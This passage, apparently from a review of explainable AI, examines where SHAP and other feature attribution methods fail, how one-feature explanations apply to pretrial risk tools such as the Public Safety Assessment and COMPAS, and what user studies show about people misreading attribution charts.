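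Attribution scores can also mislead when a model gives yes-or-no answers. One of Huang and Marques-Silva's functions answers "yes" when the fourth feature is present together with exactly two of the other three. When all four are present, the answer is "no", and removing the fourth would not change it. Yet if all combinations are equally likely, the fourth feature gets the largest attribution by size, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others. The sign gives a careful reader some protection, since a positive score cannot explain a "no", but a chart that orders features by size alone puts the irrelevant fourth feature at the top.

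Simpler rules produce milder errors. Another of their functions returns "yes" if the first feature is present along with the second, the third or both. When only the third is present, it returns "no", and only the absence of the first feature is relevant. The three features get attributions of −0.42, −0.04 and 0.08, in order. The second and third should get 0 by the logical standard, but the first clearly has the largest attribution in magnitude.

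Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's formula but changing what it divides, so that a group of features earns credit for guaranteeing the output rather than for shifting its average. In the example with two features, the first then gets all the credit and the second gets none. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) offered an earlier, partial repair and acknowledges that its revised scores can still rank features misleadingly, even for yes-or-no classifiers.

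### How often ordinary use fails

A defender of SHAP can accept all these theorems, which prove only that bad cases exist, and still doubt that such cases are common. Bilodeau and colleagues judge a test by the model on which it performs worst, but few people train models to defeat an explanation. The same objection applies to the examples of irrelevant features. *The Explanation Game* (2025) states that some of the output values of its example model were chosen specifically to force misleading scores.

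Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) show in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* that misleading scores occur in arbitrarily many yes-or-no classifiers and also in models whose output changes smoothly. In a family of models that includes the example with two features, the undeserved attribution can be arbitrarily large. These results make it harder to dismiss the examples as isolated, but such models could still be a tiny share of the models that people train. Only measurements on trained models can show how often the failures occur in practice.

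SHAP scores best in tests on models whose correct attributions are known in advance. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, built models as sums of separate effects and compared each explanation with those effects. Their error measure is 0 when the attributions have exactly the right proportions and 1 when they are unrelated to the correct ones.

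| Data | Model | SHAP error | LIME error |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Sum of smooth curves | 0.000 | 0.781 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Neural network | 0.001 | 0.062 |
| FICO (home-equity credit) | Sum of smooth curves | 0.003 | 0.949 |
| FICO (home-equity credit) | Neural network | 0.001 | 0.193 |
| Boston (house prices) | Sum of smooth curves | 0.001 | 0.709 |
| Boston (house prices) | Neural network | 0.001 | 0.182 |
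| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Neural network | 0.049 | 0.253 |

SHAP was almost exact on the three tabular data sets. In a further test on 2,000 artificial formulas, it did better than the other methods, but every method's error grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features per interaction. Carmichael and Scheirer answer the question in their title with a nuanced "no", because ordinary neural networks contain more interactions than the models they tested. Their results support SHAP more strongly than that answer suggests, though only for additive models. Where a model included a joint effect, they compared only the total for the features involved, so they did not test how SHAP divides an interaction between features.

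Bilodeau and colleagues got much less favourable results in their own experiments, because they tested what happens when a feature changes. On each of eight public data sets, five of tables and three of images, they trained ten neural networks and explained 20 cases. They then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see whether increasing or decreasing it raised the output more, and whether the output reacted strongly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on almost every data set. LIME and other methods based only on the model's behaviour near the case did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images. The tables are the better guide to ordinary use, since the "features" in the images were single pixels.

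LIME did worse than SHAP in the first set of tests and sometimes better in the second. Its straight-line fit helps predict the effect of a small change but not measure how far a curved effect has moved the output from its average. Sarpong and Commey argue that this pattern is general, and that attribution methods fail when people use them to answer questions they were not designed for. On this view, the theorems do not show that SHAP is defective.

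Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted tree models on each of 77 public data sets, changing only the random seed. In 52 of the data sets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features switched order of importance in more than 10% of the models. The share was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more, which also have more pairs that could switch. In their introduction, they describe this result as a change in the most important feature, but they counted switches in any correlated pair, so the top feature may have stayed the same in many of these data sets.

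Caraker and colleagues simulated loan refusals to measure how often the main reason for a refusal changes from one model to another. They generated 10,000 applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and three unrelated features, then trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 applicants who were refused, 43.2% would have received a different main reason from at least one of the models. Salary and bonus changed places most often, and an applicant may not care much which of the two a refusal letter mentions. But which one it named as the main reason would depend partly on chance in training.

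Correlation alone does not make the ranking of two features unstable. In a data set on breast tumours, two measurements of size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, swapped in only 2%, because one feature was clearly more important. In simulated credit data, income and debt-to-income ratio had a correlation of 0.99 but swapped only 8% of the time. Caraker and colleagues also found three correlated pairs in 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, an online lender, and none was unstable.

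## When is a one-feature explanation good enough?

The main argument for short explanations is that readers have little time, so someone has to choose what to show them. Everyday explanations are selective too. A railway company explaining a late train mentions the broken signal but not the speed limit or the length of the line, although the delay also depended on those. Passengers can fill in the rest because they know how trains normally run. Yacoby and colleagues followed similar advice from psychology when they limited their counterfactuals for judges to a single change.

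Short explanations also do less harm when a model has few interactions between features to leave out, which seems to be common in criminal courts. Reviewing research on AI and judges in *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most risk assessment instruments rely on classical statistics. The only advanced machine learning system they found in use was a random forest at Pennsylvania's parole board. Results are mixed on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. One possible reason is that these instruments use few features, which leaves few complicated patterns to find.

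### The Public Safety Assessment

Dozens of US jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment, according to *Triage Score* (2026). Its point tables are public, so anyone can recalculate a score. The two main totals, as set out in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), work like this:

| Feature | Points for missing court | Points for a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
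| Aged 22 or younger | 0 | 2 |
| Charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 | 3 |
| Prior conviction | 1 | 1 for a misdemeanour, 1 for a felony |
| Prior violent conviction | 0 | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court date in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Older missed court date | 1 | 0 |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 0 | 2 |

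The first total runs from 0 to 7 and the second from 0 to 13. A table converts each total to a score from 1 to 6. A separate total for violent arrests determines a yes-or-no flag, which becomes "yes" at 4 points.

These totals are almost additive. The violence total contains one deliberate interaction. A current violent offence adds 2 points, plus 1 more if the defendant is 20 or younger, but being that young adds nothing without a current violent offence. The first total has a small redundancy because it gives a single point for any prior conviction, so a felony adds nothing for someone who already has a misdemeanour.

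A one-feature summary suits the point total for missing court better than the total for a new arrest. Recent missed court dates can supply 4 of the 7 points in the first total, but no feature supplies more than 3 of the 13 points in the second. Courts that follow Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) don't need such a summary in any case, because they must report the results for all nine factors and keep the three scores separate.

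### From points to a recommendation

Each jurisdiction writes its own matrix, a grid that matches the two scores with a recommendation. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes a simplified version of an early matrix from Dane County, Wisconsin. If both scores were below 5, it recommended release on a signature bond, which requires no money in advance. If either score was 5 or 6, it recommended cash bail.

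The example is a 30-year-old with a pending charge, one misdemeanour conviction, two missed court dates in the past two years and a non-violent current charge. The table gives points first and the converted score in brackets.

| Change to the record | Missing court | New arrest | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 (5) | 6 (4) | Cash bail |
| No pending charge | 5 (5) | 3 (3) | Cash bail |
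| No conviction | 5 (5) | 5 (4) | Cash bail |
| No pending charge and no conviction | 4 (4) | 2 (2) | Signature bond |
| No missed court dates | 2 (3) | 4 (3) | Signature bond |

The recommendation is not additive here, even though the points are. Removing either the pending charge or the conviction leaves the recommendation unchanged, but removing both changes it. "The main reason was the missed court dates" is still a good explanation for this defendant, because the missed dates are the only feature whose removal alone changes the recommendation. They also have the largest Shapley value, ⅔ compared with ⅙ for each of the other two features, if cash bail counts as 1, a signature bond as 0, and the baseline is a defendant with none of the three features. But a reader who applied the explanation to someone else could easily be wrong, because a defendant with two missed dates and nothing else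 on file would get a signature bond.

Sometimes no single feature is decisive. Suppose the defendant is 21 and, instead of the misdemeanour, has a felony conviction and a prior sentence to incarceration. The total for missing court is still 6, and the total for a new arrest rises to 10. Without the missed court dates, the new-arrest total would be 8, which converts to a score of 5, so the matrix would still recommend cash bail. Changing any other single feature would not alter the recommendation either.

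In other cases the main reason is outside the nine factors. Someone with no criminal history who faces a first-degree violent charge scores very low. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, many jurisdictions advise judges to consider a higher release level for such charges, whatever the scores. If a judge does so, a ranking of the factors by points would miss the main reason.

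The violence flag also creates interactions. Under the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, the flag raises a defendant's risk level by one. Moving from level 1 to level 2 only adds administrative supervision, but moving from level 4 to level 5 replaces a recommendation to release with a detention hearing.

### COMPAS

COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment instrument, is harder to examine because its maker, equivant, does not publish the full formula. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) describes the COMPAS pretrial scale as a weighted linear combination of risk factors. The company's documentation describes the scales that predict reoffending as weighted sums of the defendant's current age, age at first arrest, and several subscales, such as history of violence. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the COMPAS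 questionnaire's 137 items concern defendants' needs and do not enter the risk score.

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) compared this description with records from Broward County, Florida. The lowest scores at each age formed a curve, not the straight line that a linear formula should produce. In the researchers' reconstruction, each extra year of age lowers the raw violence score by 0.205 up to about age 22, but by only 0.025 after about 48.

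A curve like this is compatible with an additive model, because the effect of age can vary with age without depending on any other feature. However, Rudin and colleagues assumed without testing that COMPAS was additive. They also had no data for some subscales, and only the company, equivant, could confirm their reconstruction. Even if the raw score is additive, equivant converts it to a score from 1 to 10 relative to a local population, so the same raw score can produce different final scores in different places. It is therefore a reasonable guess that COMPAS is roughly additive, whereas anyone can check whether the Public Safety Assessment is.

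### Choosing which features to show

When a decision-maker has time for only a few features, the designer needs a way to choose them. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, treat this as a mathematical problem. An algorithm has access to every feature of a case and shows the decision-maker the actual values of at most $k$ of them, without a score or recommendation. The decision-maker estimates the hidden features from the visible ones and then acts. The designer looks for the selection rule that minimizes the average error.

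The best rule depends on how readers interpret the selection. A naive reader takes the highlighted values at face value and fills in the rest as if the choice of features carried no information. A sophisticated reader knows the selection rule and also asks why the algorithm chose these features. Let $X$ stand for the whole case, $I$ for the set of highlighted features, $X_I$ for their values and $\sigma$ (sigma) for the selection rule. The two readers then hold these beliefs about the case:

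$$\text{naive: } P(X\mid X_I)\qquad\qquad \text{sophisticated: } P(X\mid X_I,\ \sigma(X)=I)$$

The difference can be very large. In a concrete version of one of Guo and Spiess's examples, a file has two features: whether a charge is pending and the number of missed court dates (0 or 9). All four combinations are equally likely, and the algorithm can show only one feature. It counts a pending charge as 1, adds the number of missed dates, and shows the charge status if the sum is odd or the missed dates if it is even.

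| Actual case | Shown to the reader | Sophisticated reader infers | Naive reader estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge, 0 missed dates | 0 missed dates | No charge | 50% chance of a charge |
| Charge, 0 missed dates | Charge pending | 0 missed dates | 4.5 missed dates |
| No charge, 9 missed dates | No charge pending | 9 missed dates | 4.5 missed dates |
| Charge, 9 missed dates | 9 missed dates | Charge pending | 50% chance of a charge |

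The sophisticated reader always reconstructs the whole file from one feature. The naive reader has an average squared error of 10.25, which would fall to 0.25 if the algorithm always showed the missed dates. Replacing 9 with larger odd numbers can make this gap arbitrarily large. Another example shows the opposite mismatch, where a rule designed for naive readers gives sophisticated readers far less information than they could have had.

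Guo and Spiess prove that finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is NP-hard, even if every feature is yes-or-no and the algorithm may show only one, so no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time. They show that a fast method for this problem would also give a fast way to divide any set of points into the two tightest clusters, which is known to be NP-hard.

For naive readers, the algorithm can try every set of at most $k$ features on a given case and keep the one that gives the smallest error. With 43 features and $k=3$, there are 13,288 sets to try, including the empty one. With $k=10$, there are about 1.9 billion sets of exactly ten features, so Guo and Spiess use a greedy method that adds one feature at a time, each time choosing the one that reduces the error most.

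Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers, partly because a sophisticated reader with accurate beliefs never does worse than a naive one under the same rule. When features are independent and yes-or-no, the best rule for naive readers is to show whatever is most surprising about the case. Suppose each feature in a very long list is present in 20% of cases, and the algorithm can show a tenth of the list. Their formulas give an average squared error per feature of 0.144 if the algorithm shows the same tenth every time. If it shows surprising features instead, the error is 0.096 for naive readers and 0.080 for sophisticated ones, who can infer that some unmentioned features are absent.

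### Ten features against 43

Guo and Spiess tried their method on survey data about 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. A simulated naive reader had to estimate each home's market value and other characteristics. The market value stayed hidden, which left 43 features to choose from. In the table, an error of 1 is the error of a reader who knows only the averages.

| Features shown | Same features for every home | Features chosen for each home |
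|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Ten well-chosen features gave a smaller error than all 43. When the algorithm could stop at any point, it showed a median of 25 features and the error fell to 0.13. Guo and Spiess explain that weakly relevant features can push the reader's estimate of the value in the wrong direction. For example, suppose two features are never both present, and the three remaining combinations are equally likely. When neither is present, a naive reader who learns that the first is absent raises the probability of the second from ⅓ to ½. This true information increases the reader's total squared error from 0.22 to 0.25.

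The housing result is less impressive than it looks, because the algorithm had access to each home's actual value. It picked the features that moved the reader's estimates closest to that value, so the selection itself passed on information about the hidden price. If the reader's beliefs were accurate and the algorithm had only the 43 features, no selection could beat showing all of them on average. A designer who knew the price could simply state it. Access to the price also inflates the benefit of choosing different features for each home, though the calculation with independent features shows that tailoring can help without that access.

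Showing the most useful feature of each home reduced the error to 0.39, but showing the feature that differed most from the average reduced it only to 0.93. A sophisticated reader, who asks why the algorithm chose a feature, did not always do better than a naive one. With one highlighted feature, the sophisticated reader's error was 0.34 and the naive reader's was 0.42 in data generated from the reader's own model of housing. On the real homes, which did not fit that model exactly, the sophisticated reader did slightly worse, with an error of 0.44 against the naive reader's 0.39.

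The main theory assumes that the designer and reader share the same goals, which a lender and a refused applicant do not, and that the reader knows how features vary together in the population. Guo and Spiess acknowledge that a designer with other aims could mislead readers by leaving out what matters most, even if every value shown is correct. Decision-makers also tend to have their own information, perhaps from an interview. Guo and Spiess prove that such information can only reduce a sophisticated reader's average error, but their proof does not cover naive readers.

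The theory's most important assumption is that people see the features instead of a prediction. But someone who reads a SHAP chart already has the score and wants to know how the model arrived at it. The chart's attributions describe the model, whereas highlighted features help a reader picture the case. The theory therefore supports giving busy people a few well-chosen facts, but not treating the top attribution as an explanation of the score.

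### What each simplification costs

Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, measured what happens to a model as its written form gets shorter. They started with models of loan default and fraud that multiply features together, each raised to some power. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so on that scale the models are additive. From each one they made four simpler versions:

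- The pruned model drops the features with the smallest exponents.
- The directional rule uses the remaining features but ignores the size of their effects, keeping only whether each raises or lowers the risk.
- The scorecard turns each feature into a yes-or-no condition, such as "total payment is low", worth 1 to 5 points.
- The tally counts how many of these conditions are true.

The table shows how well each version ranked the risky cases above the others, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

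| Data | Random guessing | Full | Pruned | Directional | Scorecard | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | 0.101 | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.642 | 0.329 | 0.300 |
| Account fraud | 0.094 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.639 | 0.333 | 0.291 |
| Credit default | 0.221 | 0.380 | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.303 | 0.334 |
| Card fraud | 0.002 | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.621 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

Lumadjeng and colleagues pruned four models, keeping the smallest number of features that stayed within 0.01 of the full model's performance on validation data. The loan model went from 42 features to about 6, and the others needed about 3 for each kind of fraud and about 12 for credit default. Pruning barely reduced performance, which supports the case for leaving out small effects, but none of the four models was reduced to a single feature.

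The yes-or-no conditions caused the largest loss. Lumadjeng and colleagues deliberately used a simple cut-off for each condition, usually the median, and better cut-offs might have reduced that loss. The finding is also weak evidence against the Public Safety Assessment, because most of its features are already counts or yes-or-no facts.

A simpler version of a model can predict well without matching the original. For credit default, the directional rule performed as well as the full model, but in roughly one pair of applicants out of eight, the two disagreed about which applicant was riskier. The rule would be a reasonable replacement for the model, but it could be a wrong explanation of why the original model ranked one applicant above another.

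Lumadjeng and colleagues also showed 36 people the pruned models and the three simpler forms, without performance figures. Participants correctly identified how a condition affected the prediction in 92 to 100% of answers, and on average they found the three simpler forms easier than the pruned equation. Professionals in finance and risk most often preferred the directional rule. AI researchers preferred a scorecard or tally in 72% of their choices, although those two forms had lost the most predictive performance. The sample was small and nobody made real decisions, but the result suggests that readers can't judge from a rule's clarity how much it leaves out.

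### Conditions for a single feature

For an additive score with a cut-off, simple arithmetic shows whether one feature is enough. Let $m$ be the margin, meaning the score minus the cut-off, and let $c_1, c_2, \dots, c_n$ be the points that each feature added, all of them zero or more. The first feature fully explains why the case received its label if

$$c_1>m\ \ge\ c_2+c_3+\dots+c_n$$

The left side means that the label would disappear without the first feature, and the right side means that it would remain if all the other features were absent. Both hold for the young defendant in the first additive example when the cut-off is 35 (30 > 10 ≥ 5), so "the missed date was the reason" completely explains the label.

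When features interact, a developer has to test a one-feature explanation by running the model. One run sets the named feature to its baseline value, and a second sets all the other features to theirs. If the label disappears in the first run and stays in the second, the named feature was both necessary and sufficient, relative to that baseline. If some features can lower the risk, the developer should also test combinations with only some features at baseline.

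Whether a one-feature explanation is good enough depends on what the reader wants to do with it. A defence lawyer looking for errors in a file needs to know only that correcting the named feature would change the outcome. Someone who wants to apply the reason to other cases needs the feature to have a similar effect for other people, which an additive score guarantees but a matrix does not. A reason meant as a general claim about what predicts risk should stay the same when developers retrain the model.

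The simplified Dane County matrix fails the stricter test for every defendant. A score of 5 requires at least 5 points in the missed-court total or 7 in the new-arrest total, and no single feature adds more than 4 points to the first or 3 to the second. Every cash bail recommendation from the grid therefore depends on at least two features. Only a reason that bypasses the grid, such as certain serious violent charges, can be enough by itself.

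## What do non-experts wrongly conclude from attribution charts?

People can read a correct attribution chart and still come away believing something false. Suppose a defendant sees "youth 25, missed court date 25" and concludes that correcting a clerical error about the court date would lower the score by 25 points. The earlier comparison of three rules showed that the same chart is also compatible with a larger drop or none at all. The defendant's conclusion may happen to be true, but it is an out-of-scope inference, meaning a conclusion that a reader draws from an explanation that does not support it.

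### How researchers measure misreading

A test of misreading needs some questions that people can answer from the explanation, such as which feature has the longest bar, and some for which the correct response is "cannot tell from this explanation". People who get the first kind right but give definite answers to the second have understood the chart but inferred more than it shows. Researchers often also ask people how confident they are, because a firm false belief is more likely to affect a decision than a hesitant guess.

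Misreading an explanation is different from failing to understand the model. A reader can interpret a SHAP chart correctly and still be unable to predict the model's next output, since the chart covers only one case. Someone else may learn to predict the outputs through practice while misunderstanding what the bars mean. Researchers measure understanding of the model with forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output for a new case. A low score on such a test does not prove that anyone misread a chart.

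### Four explanations compared

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 online participants in the UK, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. The models sorted people into high or low risk of a chronic disease, using up to seven measurements such as glucose, blood pressure and body mass index (BMI). About half the participants saw explanations of a decision tree. The others saw explanations of a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Everyone saw four kinds of explanation, each about a different patient and disease:

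- A feature importance chart has one bar per feature, showing how much the model relies on it overall. Unlike a SHAP chart for a single case, it has no plus or minus signs.
- A decision surface is a coloured map of how one patient's prediction would change if two features varied and the rest stayed the same.
- The counterfactual explanation gave new values for two features, such as a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 29, that would reverse the prediction.
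- The fourth explanation was the model itself, as a tree diagram or an equation with a table of weights.

For each explanation, participants judged one answerable and one unanswerable statement as true, false or impossible to infer. The unanswerable statement about the importance chart was that raising two of the features, such as BMI and insulin, would raise the predicted risk. The bars show how much the model uses each feature, but not whether increasing it raises or lowers the predicted risk. For the map and the counterfactual, the unanswerable statement was that the two features shown had influenced the patient's result more than any others.

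| Explanation | Answerable statement judged correctly | Unanswerable statement recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance chart | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures come from the coefficients of a regression that Xuan and colleagues fitted to the answers. Someone guessing at random among the three options would recognise 33% of the unanswerable statements, so participants did worse than guessing with three of the four explanations. By the same estimate, they chose "cannot infer" for about 28% of the unanswerable statements and 19% of the answerable ones, so they could barely tell the two apart.

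Participants rated the map and the importance chart as the easiest to understand. They also scored best on answerable statements and worst on unanswerable ones with these two, which led Xuan and colleagues to conclude that people misread easy explanations most. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because participants found the model itself hardest of all, yet were not significantly better at recognising its limits than those of the two easy charts. They did better only with the counterfactual, which they also rated the least detailed, so they may have noticed more readily that something was missing. A more secure finding is that people who did well on the answerable statements recognised no more of the unanswerable ones than people who did badly.

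Average confidence was only slightly lower for unanswerable statements (67 out of 100) than for answerable ones (72). People who were right about answerable statements were more confident than those who were wrong, but on unanswerable statements, those who misread the explanation were more confident. The difference was statistically clear for the importance chart and the model itself but not for the other two. The response options may explain part of this, since people who feel unsure are likely to both choose "cannot infer" and report low confidence.

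Prior knowledge also complicates the results. Many people know that a high BMI is linked to diabetes, so a participant who agreed that raising BMI would raise the predicted risk may have been relying on medical knowledge rather than the bars. That belief about the model could be correct, but it was a mistake to think that the chart confirmed it.

### What nine people read into a credit score

Interviews can show how readers reach their conclusions, which multiple-choice answers do not. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no formal training in machine learning. A neural network with six features had given an applicant called Alex a score of 31 for a higher credit limit. The participants saw three displays, one at a time: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual showing the smallest changes that would improve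 the score, and a set of curves, one per feature, showing how the score would change if that feature varied and the others stayed the same.

For each display, the interviewers asked which three features had mattered most, whether a feature's current value had helped or hurt, whether raising that value would raise the score, and what Alex could change to reach a score of 50. No display gives enough information to answer all four questions. Every participant correctly read the ranking and the signs from the SHAP chart, but participants rarely said that they couldn't answer a question from a display. The table lists the unsupported inferences they drew instead.

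| Display | Unsupported inference | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | The size and sign of a contribution show what changing the feature would do | 1, 2, 4, 9 |
| SHAP chart | The signs show which way to change each feature to improve the score | 1, 4, 6 |
| Counterfactual | The features in the smallest change are the most important | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 |
| Counterfactual | The direction of the change shows whether the current value helped or hurt | 5, 6, 8, 9 |
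| Counterfactual | Changing the feature further would keep having the same effect | 6 |
| Curves | The height or shape of a curve shows how important the feature is | All nine |
| Curves | Alex's position on a curve shows how much the current value contributed | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 |
| Curves | The same trends hold for other applicants | All nine |

Each person drew at least three of these eight inferences, and participants 4 and 6 drew six.

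Participant 1 saw that three features had contributed negatively and concluded that their values must be low and that Alex needed to raise them. This reasoning works for a feature such as income, where a low value lowers the score, but not for late payments. An applicant with four late payments, compared with an average of one, gets a negative attribution because the number is too high, and raising it would make the score worse. Common sense would probably prevent that mistake, but not with an unfamiliar feature. The sign shows whether the current value raises or lowers the score relative to the baseline, not what the next change would do. In the earlier example, Lender B gave income a positive attribution even though a small pay rise would have lowered the applicant's score.

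Seven people treated the features in a counterfactual as the most important ones. That is often a good guess, but near a threshold even a feature that contributes little can determine the label, as youth did in the additive example with a cut-off of 42.

Xuan and colleagues call an explanation "leaky" if it hides details that a reader needs to judge whether a conclusion is sound. Whether a display is leaky therefore depends on the question the reader is trying to answer. On this account, the participants replaced the missing details with their own assumptions about how the display worked. Someone who doesn't know how software draws a curve has no obvious reason to doubt that a steep curve means an important feature.

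The interviewers then showed all three displays on one screen. Together the displays contained the answer to every question, but seeing them side by side did not reliably correct the earlier mistakes. Participant 1 had ranked the features by their curves, saw that the SHAP chart seemed to match, and took this to confirm that curves show importance. Participant 7 did not understand the SHAP chart and kept using the curves for everything. A chatbot that answered questions with further explanations also left some beliefs unchanged. After reading about the SHAP chart, participant 8 still thought that the features in the counterfactual must be the important ones.

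Nine interviews are too few to show how common each inference is. But the same researchers later tested 316 people online, and those who saw only a SHAP chart recognised just 29% of the unanswerable questions.

### From single cases to the whole model

All nine participants assumed that what they had learned about Alex applied to other applicants. A related bias is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand complex things. Rozenblit and Keil, who named it in 2002, found that people rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain how a device or a natural phenomenon works.

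Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this illusion among people using SHAP. They built a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests, each with a random forest's estimate of the risk of default. The model used seven features, and the colour of each feature's cell showed whether it raised or lowered the estimate, and by how much. Participants could load other requests or enter an invented one to see its predicted risk. Forty people took part under supervision by video call, and another 107 did so online by themselves. Participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several stages.

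| Stage | Supervised (40) | Online (107) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the attributions | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's output for new cases | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their own results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The prediction test had eight questions, and random guessing would give 1.86 correct answers on average. The supervised group got 2.85 right and the online group 2.66, so people had learned something about the model, but it helped them answer less than one more question correctly than guessing would.

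In the supervised group, ratings fell when people had to put their understanding into words, as in the original psychological studies. The online group had spent less than half as long exploring the spreadsheet, and its ratings barely changed until participants saw their results, after which 67% lowered their ratings.

These results show that people overrate their understanding after looking at SHAP values, but they are weaker evidence that SHAP values cause the problem. The online group rated its understanding at 4.33 before seeing any attributions, and the attributions added only 0.42. No comparison group took the test without seeing attributions. The online group's ratings fell most after people learned they had done badly, which would probably lower ratings on any difficult test.

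Six of the supervised participants thought aloud as they worked, which showed how they generalised from single cases. They scanned the colours for patterns, formed rules and looked for exceptions. Some found it hard to decide whether an unusual case should change a rule. Others assumed that a feature's effect always runs in one direction, and called the model illogical when it did not.

### Highlighted words

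Software that explains a text classifier often colours each word according to its attribution. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people can read these colours, a task that requires no inference beyond the display. Fifty participants saw 150 English sentences from reviews and rated how important one word in each had been to a model that judges whether reviews are positive or negative. The researchers had assigned the colours at random. No rating is correct for a given shade, so they measured whether irrelevant properties of a word changed its rating.

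Colour depth had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, as it should. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, and were higher for words in short sentences and words with a strongly positive or negative meaning. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they could not see why punctuation would matter. They were rating how important it ought to be, but the question was how important it had been to the model.

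Schuff and colleagues ran two further studies to see which of these effects would recur. In one, 25 German speakers rated words in sentences for a fact-checking model. In the other, 60 people saw English reviews, this time with real attributions from Integrated Gradients. Word length was the only irrelevant property that distorted ratings in all three studies. It probably did so because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Capital letters and the word's position in the sentence affected ratings only in the German study. Because the studies tested many properties, an effect that appeared only once deserves less weight.

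In both English studies, people's rating of a word depended on both its shade and how that shade ranked within the sentence. A feature with a small attribution can therefore seem important because the others are paler.

### Accurate highlights and understanding of the model

Participants in these studies misread explanations. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much an accurate explanation helps people understand a model. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into class A or class B. Each line contained one decisive stretch, a peak for A or a valley for B, among random bumps of similar size. A coloured band marked the part the AI had supposedly used. The band overlapped the decisive stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers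 for 20 new lines and described the pattern it used.

| Overlap of the band | Correct predictions | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Random guessing would score 50%. People did clearly better with accurate bands than with bands that had an overlap of 70% or less, but reducing the overlap from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. The difference in results between 100% and 85% overlap could be real or due to chance.

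The averages hide large differences between people. With fully accurate bands, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 80% of the answers, while many of the others scored close to chance. No one in the two least accurate groups got more than 75% right. Even a fully accurate band only shows readers where to look, and they still have to work out that a peak means A and a valley means B.

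Participants who made good predictions did not always describe the model correctly. Of the 23 successful participants, 12 described the right pattern, nine described a wrong one and two reported none. Some may have learned a rule they could not put into words. Participants' ratings of their own understanding were also unreliable. In the group with 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group as a whole did little better than chance. With fully accurate bands, 59% agreed.

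Someone who saw a misplaced band and described the wrong pattern may have read the display correctly, in which case the error was in the explanation. These results are therefore weak evidence about out-of-scope inference. They do show that many readers fail to understand even a simple rule when given an accurate explanation. Baer and colleagues had no group without bands, so they could not tell whether the misplaced bands were useless or harmful.

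### Data scientists as readers

If these errors came only from a lack of training, people who build models should avoid them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 novice and 12 expert data scientists. Most participants had a master's degree or a doctorate, so even the "novices" were not lay people. All 23 explored the Titanic passenger data with SHAP charts, and could also write their own code, before answering ten multiple-choice questions about the model and the data.

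Novices got 80.9% right and experts 74.2%. The groups were so small that the gap could easily be chance, but there is no sign that experience improved the reading of SHAP charts. Confidence was almost the same in both groups, at about 6 out of 7. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the difference in scores to working style. Novices studied every chart and used them to guide their exploration, whereas experts began with a hypothesis and consulted SHAP selectively. They think novices risk relying too much on the charts and experts risk being too rigid.

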